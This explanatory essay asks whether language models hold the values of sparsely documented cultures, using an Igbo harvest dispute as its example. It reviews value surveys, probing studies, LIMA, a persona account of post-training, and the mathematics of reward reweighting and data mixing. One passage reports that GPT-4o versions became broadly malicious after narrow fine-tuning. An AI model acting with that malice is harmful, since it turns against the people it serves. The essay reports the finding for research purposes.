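# Whether sparsely represented cultural values can be recovered from pretrained language models

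## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model learns about cultures from text, and some cultures are much better documented than others. American family life fills novels, advice columns and discussion forums, while other peoples pass on much of what they believe by word of mouth or write it in languages that are rare online. When asked how someone ought to live, a model tends to answer as people from well-documented cultures would, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the model learned the values of rarely documented cultures but doesn't use them. Others think it never learned them. Still others think it learned the values but not how much each culture cares about them. The remedy depends on which view is right, because a sentence in the prompt may be enough to bring out something the model already learned, while something it never learned has to come from new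 data.

Suppose two branches of an Igbo family in southern Nigeria disagree about how to share the harvest from their common land, and one asks an AI assistant what would be fair. The assistant recommends an equal portion for every individual. An elder might have quoted the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke*, which tells people to share by extended family first and then by nuclear family. The proverb comes from a set of test questions that Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built with native speakers. In that question, strict equality between individuals is the wrong answer that they label the "Western default". About 30 million people speak Igbo, but theirs is still a *sparsely represented culture*, because the term refers to how rarely a culture appears in the training text, not to the size of its population.

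The dispute is invented, but assistants do lean this way. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). In the Nigerian part of the study, the advice averaged 4.17 when the prompt named no country and about 3.8 when it included "I am from Nigeria". Jeripity Venkata's survey benchmark for Nigeria is about 2. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the benchmark gives Nigeria the lowest possible score on one question, which could only happen if every Nigerian in the survey had picked the same extreme answer. The shift from 4.17 to 3.8 does not depend on the benchmark, and it shows that the models associate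 something with Nigeria. It does not show whether they lack further knowledge of Nigerian values or have it and don't use it.

### Selecting a value and supplying one

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In *pretraining*, the longer stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the result to an extremely sophisticated autocomplete engine that must simulate many kinds of characters to predict what they would write next. *Post-training* then uses instructions, preferences or rewards to adjust how one of those characters, the assistant, responds. An American-sounding answer could come from either stage. Jeripity Venkata suggests that both contribute, because English-language advice writing is heavily individualist and many of the people whose ratings guide post-training probably are too.

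*Selection* means making a model act on values it already represents, through prompts, light training or *steering*, which alters the model's internal activations as it runs. *Supply* means adding information the model lacked about a culture's values. These terms adapt a more general distinction. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate training that makes reachable behaviour more likely from training that changes which behaviour is reachable. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes much the same distinction between elicitation and teaching.

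Li and Liu's mathematics shows why the line matters. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the pretrained model gives answer y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward that training attaches to that answer. Developers usually penalise drift away from the pretrained model, with a strength β. The best solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β).

Training of this kind multiplies probabilities that are already there. Suppose the model answers "equal portions" 90% of the time and gives the Igbo answer, "extended family first", 1% of the time. For the Igbo answer to overtake, its reward must be higher by more than β times the logarithm of 90, or about 4.5β. That is feasible, and a hundred attempts would produce the answer at least once with a probability of 63%, so training would probably have an example to reward. If the Igbo answer starts at one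 in a billion, the reward advantage must exceed about 21β, and in practice the answer never comes up. Language models give nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so asking whether a model *could* produce an answer is not very useful. Li and Liu instead ask what it can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and training, a set they call its "accessible support".

Better scores after training therefore do not show which of the two happened. If a developer trains a model on a thousand Igbo answers and it then gives better Igbo advice, the answers may have taught it something new or only led it to use habits it already had. Responses to a prompt that gives only a culture's name are clearer evidence, because the name does not describe the values, so the model must have stored whatever it produces. The goal is to find *latent values*, which the model represents and can apply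 to new cases after prompting or light training but does not show by default. A model that only repeats the proverb about sharing does not meet this standard. It would have to apply the same priority to a new case, such as who pays for a cousin's schooling.

### How researchers measure values

Facts about a culture are easier to test than its values, and benchmarks often include both. Uzor and colleagues, for instance, ask how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. A model could memorize the answer and still give advice about inheritance that reflects American values.

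The usual standard for values proper is the World Values Survey (WVS), a long questionnaire on religion, family, politics and other topics given to samples of ordinary people. It has covered more than 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, and its eighth wave runs from 2024 to 2026. Most work on language models uses the seventh wave. Combined with the European Values Study, a sister survey, that wave has answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions.

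The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced this large set of answers to a map with two axes, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin, which is roughly what the Igbo family is arguing about. Only ten survey questions determine a country's position.

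Geert Hofstede, whose first survey covered IBM employees in 40 countries, used six dimensions. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* defines them roughly as follows:

- Individualism: how far people feel independent of larger groups.
- Power distance: how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal.
- Masculinity: how far a society endorses force and expects men to be tough.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how uneasy people are with ambiguity.
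- Long-term orientation: how far people see the world as changing and prepare for the future.
- Indulgence: how free people feel to follow their impulses.

Each dimension combines answers to four questions, and countries score from about 0 to 100. Hofstede warns that the numbers mean nothing in themselves and that only the worldwide pattern matters, so researchers often compare the ranking of countries in a model's answers with their ranking in the survey. Both frameworks also report values by country, so they include Igbo values as part of a Nigerian average.

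An average can hide a good deal even within one people, so many researchers compare whole distributions: the share of a population choosing each answer (its *survey profile*) against the share of a model's replies. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other. For a question with K ordered options, add up the differences between the two cumulative shares at each option short of the last, then divide by K − 1. The result runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (everyone at opposite ends). Here is an invented question, "How important is it to consult the extended family?", with two invented models:

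| | Not important | Somewhat | Very | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10% | 20% | 70% | |
| Model A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Model B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.60 |

For Model A, the cumulative shares differ by 0 at the first option and 0.6 at the second, which gives (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.30. For Model B, they differ by 0.6 at both, which gives (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.60. Each model puts 60% of its answers in the wrong place, so a measure that ignored the order of the options would give them the same score, even though Model B's misplaced answers are twice as far from where they should be.

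Distances of this size can occur in practice. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) used the WVS question on how important God is in one's life, answered from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a mid-level education, 37% chose 10. Bielik, a Polish model instructed to answer as such a man, chose 5 in 90% of its replies. The distance between the model's answers and the men's was 0.365.

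Scores like these can change with the order of the answer options. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) had GPT-4o answer the ten map questions as a Bangladeshi. Its answers matched the survey on eight questions, but on only four when they reversed the order of the options. Whether even a stable match would show that a model holds a value is a separate question.

### Four things that can be sparse

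"The model lacks Igbo values" can mean at least four things.

The simplest possibility is that the model lacks the *value concept*, meaning that nothing in it corresponds to the idea that the extended family's claim comes before the household's. In that case, a prompt that only names the Igbo could not elicit the concept, and someone would have to supply it.

Alternatively, the model may have the concept but not the weight that the culture gives it. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) describes values as an ordered system of priorities, in which trade-offs between competing values guide what people do. Loyalty to kin and equal treatment are familiar ideas almost everywhere, and a model can represent both well while ranking them as an American would. It would then need the Igbo ordering, which is a much smaller addition than a new concept.

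A model may also represent the right ordering without any *link* between it and the culture's name or language. Such a model gives good advice when told that the family puts its lineage first, but reverts to American advice when told only that the family is Igbo or when addressed in Igbo. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares cues of this kind in three models. With no cue, the models scored 22 to 26 points higher on English-speaking countries than on others when they had to write their own answers. Stating the relevant value narrowed the gap only to 20 to 22 points, and adding the country's name narrowed it to 6 to 7. For the countries in that test, the name therefore elicited much that the stated value alone did not. A country's name is a less precise cue for an Igbo family, since "Nigeria" covers many other peoples as well.

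The remaining term is *application* to everyday situations. Uzor and colleagues asked the same 59 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once asking for an explanation in the model's own words. GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87% of the time, but only 2.3% of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97% and 26%. (Both are old models by now, and a single native speaker graded the explanations.) Uzor and colleagues take the gap as a sign that multiple-choice options let a model find the answer by matching patterns, with little understanding. It could also mean that the models store knowledge they fail to use. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found a gap with values too, comparing the values that GPT-4o mini stated for twelve countries with the actions it chose in line with those values. Most of the 56 values matched fairly well, but the exceptions included "Independent"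 and "Choosing Own Goals", which family disputes tend to be about.

Hardly any experiments test all four, so we have to sort the evidence on prompts, steering and training by which of the four each experiment tests. If a model's survey answers move towards Nigerian ones when the prompt includes the word "Nigeria", this shows that the model links the word to some weights. It is little evidence of whether the model would settle the harvest dispute as the elder would.

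### The first probing study

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) was the earliest systematic test, and it predates today's assistants. Its three models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) were pretrained on about a hundred languages and could do little more than fill in a missing word. The researchers therefore turned the WVS and Hofstede questions into sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and compared the probability of "important" with that of "unimportant". They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, each standing for one country, such as Greek for Greece and Urdu for Pakistan.

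On the WVS questions, the answers differed significantly for 42% to 51% of country pairs, depending on the model. But the models' ordering of countries did not correlate significantly with the survey's in any WVS category or on any Hofstede dimension. With 13 countries, only a strong correlation would have reached significance, so a weak match is still possible. The models' disagreement with one another is stronger evidence against a match. For individualism, the country scores of mBERT and XLM correlated at −0.14, although both models had learned from Wikipedia. If each had absorbed the real values of the 13 populations, their scores should have agreed far better. Some of the variation may reflect how the translated sentences were worded.

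Arora and colleagues suspected that the training text did not reflect the values people report in surveys, because a small and unrepresentative group of editors writes each Wikipedia edition, and people express themselves differently online than they do to a survey interviewer. Their sample also excluded the least documented cultures, because they required at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles in a language. Tagalog, the smallest edition in the sample, had about 43,000 articles, compared with 2.7 million for German.

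Of the four things that can be sparse, the study tested only the link between a language and a set of weights. The probes never named a country or described a way of life, so a model that had learned Pakistani priorities without tying them to Urdu would have failed in the same way as a model that had never learned them.

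## The case that the values are already in the model

Researchers who expect to find latent values think that when a large modern model misses a culture's priorities, it has usually learned them but not linked them to the culture's name or language. They argue that a model cannot predict what people write without representing what those people care about, and that an assistant sounds American mainly because developers trained it to play one character. If they are right, an elder's view of a fair harvest, for example, is already in the model, and a good prompt or a little training would select it.

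The case rests on the alignment researcher John Wentworth's argument about prediction, a 2023 hypothesis about post-training, and Anthropic's more recent account of how assistants get their characters. None of these was about rare cultures, so each needs an extra step before it applies to the Igbo.

### Learning values and pointing to them

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) starts from an imaginary computer model that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict anything they would do, so in one sense it contains everything there is to know about their values. But no part of it is labeled "values", so a developer who wanted a machine to act on them would still have to specify which pattern among the molecules to use. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is "pointing to the thing", not learning it. Any model that predicts the human world well enough must have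 human values embedded in it somewhere, whatever its design.

Real networks cannot track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Wentworth expects them to learn *natural abstractions*, concepts that keep only the information about an object that matters far away from it. The exact grooves in a tree's bark make no difference to anything across the field, but the fact that it is a tree often does. Some networks represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple direction in their internal activations, although nobody trained them to do so. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. Later training on human feedback could then lead a model to use that representation, because doing so would be an easy way to score well.

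Wentworth is much less confident about this last step, and gives the whole path to a well-aligned AI only about a 10% chance. Feedback is always a stand-in for what people want. It has to be good enough to indicate their values, but too noisy for the model to learn the habits of whoever collected it. The same problem arises with cultures. If a developer rewards answers about Igbo family life that three annotators in Lagos approve of, the model may represent both what Igbo families want and what educated city-dwellers write about them. If the annotators' approval matches the city-dwellers' writing more closely, training will favor what the city-dwellers write.

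For a sparsely represented culture, though, the weakest step in the argument is the earlier assumption that the model predicts text "well enough". Pretraining rewards average accuracy over a whole corpus. If one document in a million concerns Igbo life, a model could predict all of those documents badly with almost no effect on its average accuracy. What people everywhere have in common affects nearly every document, so it is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. Igbo priorities affect few documents and may be the kind of detail that a summary omits. Wentworth's 70% is an estimate for human values in general, and it would be a mistake to apply it to each culture separately.

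### What a thousand examples can change

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known experiment behind this view, tested how little post-training a model needs. The researchers trained a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and responses, with no human ratings. They took most of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote 200 themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of commercial systems. They rated its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65% of cases.

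Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

A smaller result in the same paper is more relevant to values. Thirteen of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers wrote responses that refused them wholly or in part. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. Thirteen examples are too few to teach a model what harm is, so it presumably had the concept already. Thirteen Igbo judgements about family property might work in the same way, but this is less certain because English text has many examples of people refusing to help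 with something wrong and very few of Igbo elders dividing a harvest.

The hypothesis was also about style and format, whereas putting the lineage before the household is a value. Later work has questioned how well the experiments support even the hypothesis itself. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that they show superficial methods working "to a certain degree" without fully validating the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis's vague terms and points out that its supporters rely on different kinds of evidence: some adapt a model with few examples, some by changing few of its parameters, and some with prompts alone.

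A thousand examples can supply far more information about a culture than a prompt that only names the Igbo. The LIMA training set contained about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is several books' worth of text. A set of that size about Igbo life could teach a model a great deal it didn't know. Success with only a thousand examples is therefore weak evidence that training drew out values the model already had, unless the model also does well on matters the examples leave out.

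### Characters learned from text

Anthropic's persona selection model, from February 2026, extends the idea from formats to whole characters. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and David secretly wants the same job, a language model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. The assistant is another such character, and on this account each post-training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Training on a response that a certain kind of person would give makes the assistant more like that kind of person in other ways too.

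This would explain some odd experimental results. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Bird names carry no information about the number of states, so the model must have drawn on a stored picture of the nineteenth century. This is the closest Anthropic's evidence comes to selecting another society's outlook. By analogy, training a model on a few Igbo judgements about harvests might bring out Igbo views on school fees and inheritance. However, nineteenth-century America left an enormous printed record, and the number of states is a fact, not a value.

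Anthropic also cites evidence from inside the model. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after training on narrow examples of bad behaviour. One internal feature strongly influenced the malice, and it also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. The narrow training seems to have strengthened a character type that the model already represented. Anthropic cautions that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

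How far post-training can go beyond selection is unsettled. Anthropic describes a strict view on which fine-tuning only shifts probability between hypotheses already in the model, and considers this view somewhat too strong. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, which fits the strict view. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles appear to acquire the skill from scratch, which conflicts with it.

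One of Anthropic's recommendations weakens this case for rare cultures. Some traits that developers want in an AI, such as being comfortable with being switched off, seldom appear in fiction, so Anthropic advises writing new material that shows them and adding it to the pretraining data. It cites Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to that data made the resulting assistant behave better. An Igbo elder settling a land dispute is also a rare character in English text. If such elders are rare enough, the persona selection model implies that developers should add pretraining material about them too.

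### How much rarity costs

How rare is too rare? The mathematics of post-training gives a partial answer, and at first sight it favours the optimists.

The reward-training formula given earlier multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The pretrained model provides the starting beliefs, and the reward is the evidence.

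Suppose raters give a reward of 1 to every response that fits a culture's values and 0 to every other. Let ε be the share of fitting responses before training and q the share afterwards. Then

q / (1 − q) = [ε / (1 − ε)] · exp(1/β).

If fitting responses start at 1 in 1,000, their odds are 1 to 999. To reach 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, training must multiply those odds by 9 × 999 = 8,991. The natural logarithm of 8,991 is about 9.1, so the weight on the reward, 1/β, must be about 9.1 (β ≈ 0.11). If fitting responses are a thousand times rarer, at 1 in 1,000,000, the weight must be about 16.0, which is only about three-quarters higher.

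The other cost is how far the model has to move from its original behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here comes to

q · ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − ε)].

When q is 90%, the result is about 5.9 nats if ε is 1 in 1,000 and about 12.1 nats if ε is 1 in 1,000,000. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

Few-shot examples follow the same logic. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats them as evidence about which task the model faces. Each possible task starts with some probability, and every example multiplies that probability by how likely the example is under that task. Suppose someone with the culture's values is about 1.65 times as likely as the model's default character to give each sample answer, so that each example provides 0.5 nats of evidence. If the model initially gives the culture's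 values a probability of 1 in 1,000, it needs ln 999, or 6.9 nats, to reach even odds, which takes 14 examples. If the initial probability is 1 in 1,000,000, it needs 28 examples.

| Starting share of fitting responses | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the reward (1/β) to reach 90% | 9.1 | 16.0 |
| Divergence from the pretrained model | 5.9 nats | 12.1 nats |
| Examples in the prompt to reach even odds | 14 | 28 |
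| Average attempts to get one fitting response | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Most of these requirements grow with the logarithm of rarity, so rarity alone is a mild obstacle. The exception is the number of attempts, because reward training has to sample a fitting response before it can reward one. If only 1 response in 1,000,000 fits, training may never get started, even though the formula describes a reachable end point. Training on sample answers written by people avoids this search, but the writers have to know the culture well enough to produce them.

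The figures of 14 and 28 are also optimistic. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that examples add evidence to a model's starting odds, but that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grew as the number of examples raised to the power 0.75, for example, the model would need 34 and 84 examples, and even 84 short answers fit easily in a prompt.

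The formula also shows how post-training could hide a value without erasing it. Korbak and colleagues note that most studies of training on human feedback recruited raters only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. Suppose such raters give a reward of 1 to the default answer and 0 to the Igbo one, and 1/β is again 9.1. An Igbo answer that the pretrained model gave 1% of the time would fall to about 1 in 890,000. An equal and opposite reward would, in theory, restore it to exactly 1%. So if an assistant never expresses a value unprompted, that is poor evidence that the pretrained model lacks it.

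### What reweighting cannot reach

This arithmetic assumes that the fitting responses already have some meaningful probability. Reweighting cannot create a pattern that the model lacks, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Fan explicitly requires the reference model to give a positive probability to every response that the target includes. Language models technically meet this requirement, but a response that comes up only by accident is not evidence of a stored value.

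With too little data, a simple learner can assign an event a probability of exactly zero. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner that counts flips to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the learner sees 1,000 flips, there is a 37% chance that it sees no heads. It then sets the probability of heads to zero, and no reward can raise it. Language models are less brittle because they can generalise from related patterns, such as other peoples also putting lineage first, but they may still store nothing about a pattern that appears too rarely.

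Chen and colleagues' main result is more encouraging. They show mathematically that next-token prediction tends to give good responses enough probability for later selection to work, and that this can happen well before the model's overall predictions become accurate. But they assume that the training data contain good responses at a reasonable rate, and say there is "little hope" otherwise. Whether this assumption holds for a sparsely represented culture is in dispute.

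Some behaviour is also hard to reach because it depends on a chain of unlikely steps, which Li and Liu distinguish from a rare response that appears complete after enough attempts. The verdict "extended family first" is a single phrase that a model might occasionally produce by chance. A full settlement of the harvest dispute might have to take account of seniority, who worked the land, what each household owes the others and how to keep the peace. If a model makes each of five such steps in the Igbo way one time in ten, independently of the others, it makes all five only one time in 100,000. Rewarding the final verdict does little in this case. Li and Liu suggest rewarding the intermediate steps, searching over partial answers or bringing in outside information, and they class the resulting gains as closer to creating a capability than to eliciting one.

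*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that prompts also have limits. The Google DeepMind team trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with a new randomly biased coin for each sequence, and then tried to adapt the networks to narrower targets. When the target was a single coin with a 20% chance of heads, a short *soft prompt* (a string of tuned numerical vectors) could bring the network's predictions close to the best possible. The best ordinary prompt of the same length did worse. When the target was an equal mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, even soft prompts failed to produce the best predictions, although pretraining had covered both coins. Changing the network's weights could produce them.

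This is because a prompt works as evidence about which coin is in play, and more evidence tends to narrow the possibilities to one. If half the people in a community put the lineage first and half put the household first, a prompt can make a model answer like a member of either camp, or like someone who wavers on every question. It is much harder to write one prompt that makes the model answer consistently as a member of one camp half the time and of the other camp the rest of the time. A developer could write a separate prompt for each camp and mix the answers, but would have to know how large the camps are. Genewein and colleagues also identify a harder case, in which the target requires behaviour unlike anything in pretraining. Prompts can fail there too, where changes to the weights succeed.

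Their networks were tiny, and they caution that the Bayesian account cannot explain everything that large models do with a prompt. Still, the account suggests that failing to bring out values by prompting is weaker evidence that a model lacks them than failing to bring them out by training.

### Rare facts that models store but fail to recall

The most direct evidence that large models store more about rare subjects than their answers reveal comes from a study of factual knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than 4 million responses to distinguish facts a model never stored (empty shelves) from facts it stored but could not recall (lost keys).

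The storage test checked whether a model could supply a fact when given an article's text up to the point where the fact appeared. In the recall test, the model had to answer four differently worded questions about the fact correctly, without the article. The questions ran in both directions, so a model might have to say where Oasis played its first gig and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

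GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they could not recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately. Recall failures were concentrated on rare facts, as a comparison between the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages shows for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% |

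Letting the model reason before it answered raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. Across the models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but failed to recall, and only 5% to 20% of those it had not stored. Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. They also found that models could pick the answers to reversed questions in a multiple-choice test but struggled to produce them unaided. Uzor and colleagues saw a similar gap on Igbo culture, where models chose the right option far more often than they could explain it.

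Larger models stored far more of the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the study, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of them, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. Failures in small or old models, including those that Arora and colleagues probed, are therefore weak evidence about what the largest current models contain.

The study tested facts from Wikipedia, not values. If values behaved like these facts, the optimists would be largely right that the values of rarely documented cultures are in the model and that the remaining work is getting them out. But developers are likely to include even seldom-visited Wikipedia pages in their training data, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other sources. A comparable test of values might give a model the opening of a real family's deliberation and check whether it continues with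 the family's own reasoning. This test requires a written record, so it could not be run where people settle such matters aloud and nobody writes them down.

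## The case that the values are missing and must be supplied

The opposing camp thinks a model often answers an Igbo family as an American would because it never learned how Igbo families reason. Perhaps almost nobody wrote that reasoning down, or perhaps it appears too rarely in the pretraining text for the model to retain any of it. Either way, somebody has to supply the missing values, by adding text to the training data or by giving the model a relevant document when it answers.

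Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, give the fullest recent statement of this view in *The Culture Funnel*. They object that most work on cultural alignment assumes the knowledge is "already present but just needs eliciting", and they examined the training data to test this assumption.

### What the training data contain

Sahu and colleagues had a language model label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by whether each had cultural content, what kind it was and which country it concerned. The table gives the share of cultural items in one widely used dataset from each stage of training, first for all subjects and then for the humanities and arts alone.

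| Stage of training | All subjects | Humanities and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 65% | 88% |
| Instructions | 12% | 49% |
| Preferences | 18% | 36% |
| Reasoning | 0.8% | 26% |

The overall share does not fall steadily, since the preference data contain more culture than the instruction data. Much of the drop comes from a change of subject, as about 89% of the reasoning items are mathematics, which rarely involves customs. But the share also falls within the humanities, so subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The labelling method may account for some of the rest. The model labelled whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens for pretraining but only the user's prompt for the later stages, and a longer text is more likely to mention something cultural.

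Even if the funnel is real, it fits the latent-value view at least as well. If two-thirds of pretraining documents have cultural content, a model has had plenty of opportunity to learn about cultures, and the scarcity of such content in later training stages would explain why the assistant doesn't show what it learned.

The 65% is also a poor guide to how much of a model's training text is about values. Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each other language, which gives a small language as much weight as German. They also defined culture broadly, so that a request to add up the costs of a wedding in India counts as cultural, as do 95% of translation requests. In every dataset, most of the cultural items were facts or general references like these rather than shared moral and political attitudes, which had a separate label. People also found it hard to tell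 the types of culture apart. When three native speakers labelled the same prompts, their agreement on the type ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The annotators agreed much more about which country a prompt concerned, scoring 0.71 or more in six of the seven language groups, so the geographical findings are the stronger evidence. A few countries account for most of the cultural content, and only one African country is among the 50 most frequent places in the pretraining sample, even though the sample gave small languages so much extra weight. Sahu and colleagues add that rarely mentioned places are doubly hard to learn about, because few documents describe them and those that do are likely to be in rare languages.

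Some non-Western countries are also well documented. India comes first in both the pretraining and the instruction data. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more facts about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain. Finding latent Indian or Japanese values in a model therefore tells us little about whether Igbo values are latent in it too.

Sahu and colleagues also tried two remedies on small models with 3.35 billion parameters. They first took a finished assistant and trained it further on 474,800 items labelled as cultural. Its score on NormAd, where the model judges whether someone's behaviour in a short story is acceptable in a given country, rose by only 0.2 points. Its score on a test of everyday cultural facts fell by 0.8 points, and its maths score fell by 5. Sahu and colleagues suspect that text written or chosen for its cultural content would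 work better than text filtered from general-purpose data.

Their other remedy was to train a base model on all 3.1 million items with the labels attached, so that a prompt about Korean office manners came with a tag reading "Korea". Compared with training on the same items without tags, this raised the NormAd score from 65.4 to 73.4. (The gain is fragile. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the tagged version did about four points worse than the untagged one.)

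That gain fits poorly with the paper's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Both versions learned from the same 3.1 million items, and a "Korea" tag contains no information about what Koreans find acceptable. If the tags helped, they probably strengthened the link between a country's name and material the model already had, which is closer to selecting existing information than to supplying new information.

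Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of its pretraining it later forgets. To answer either question, we need to know when a model stores information from its training data, which we can't learn by counting documents.

### How a model can read something 3,000 times and not store it

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this with 320,000 short biographies of invented people, each giving a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, trained models from scratch on the mixture, and asked the models to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

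The researchers varied the *mixing ratio*, the share of the training text that consisted of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters gave these results after training on 32 billion tokens:

| Mixing ratio | Attributes recalled |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so at a ratio of 0.20 the model had learned essentially nothing. Gu and colleagues then trained it for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero.

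The model had enough capacity to store these facts. Earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that language models can store about two bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for a model of this size. A person's city, university, major and employer together take about 30 bits, estimated from how often guesses would be right by chance, so storing those attributes for all 320,000 people would take about 10 million bits. Adding birth dates would keep the total below about 20 million bits.

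Gu and colleagues explain the result by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes whatever is worth most for its weight. The model's "weight limit" is its capacity of M bits, and an item's worth is how much it improves the model's predictions over the whole corpus. Let r be the mixing ratio and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Every bit spent on the biographies then lowers the overall prediction error by r·p. Bits spent on web text have diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns come first. The model starts to store biographies only when they offer the better return:

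r·p > (1 − r) · A · α / M^(α+1)

The right-hand side is the value of using one more bit for web text when the model already uses M bits for it. The constants A and α describe how quickly prediction error falls as models grow.

This inequality does not depend on the length of training. Longer training shows the model each biography more often, but it also shows it more web text, which is still the better use of capacity. The limit is less absolute in real training, but Gu and colleagues found that the time needed to learn the biographies grew exponentially or faster as the ratio fell, so learning them soon becomes impractical. An Igbo way of settling land disputes would likewise have to compete for capacity with far more common English idioms.

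From one training step to the next, models seem to forget what they learned from rare material. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare knowledge, that each document adjusts the model's parameters slightly and that later documents on common subjects tend to overwrite the adjustments from a rare one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) observed this in small artificial networks in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They repeatedly withheld a rare task for over a thousand training steps and then briefly reintroduced it. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time it reappeared and lost it before the next time, while wide networks retained what they had learned and improved on it.

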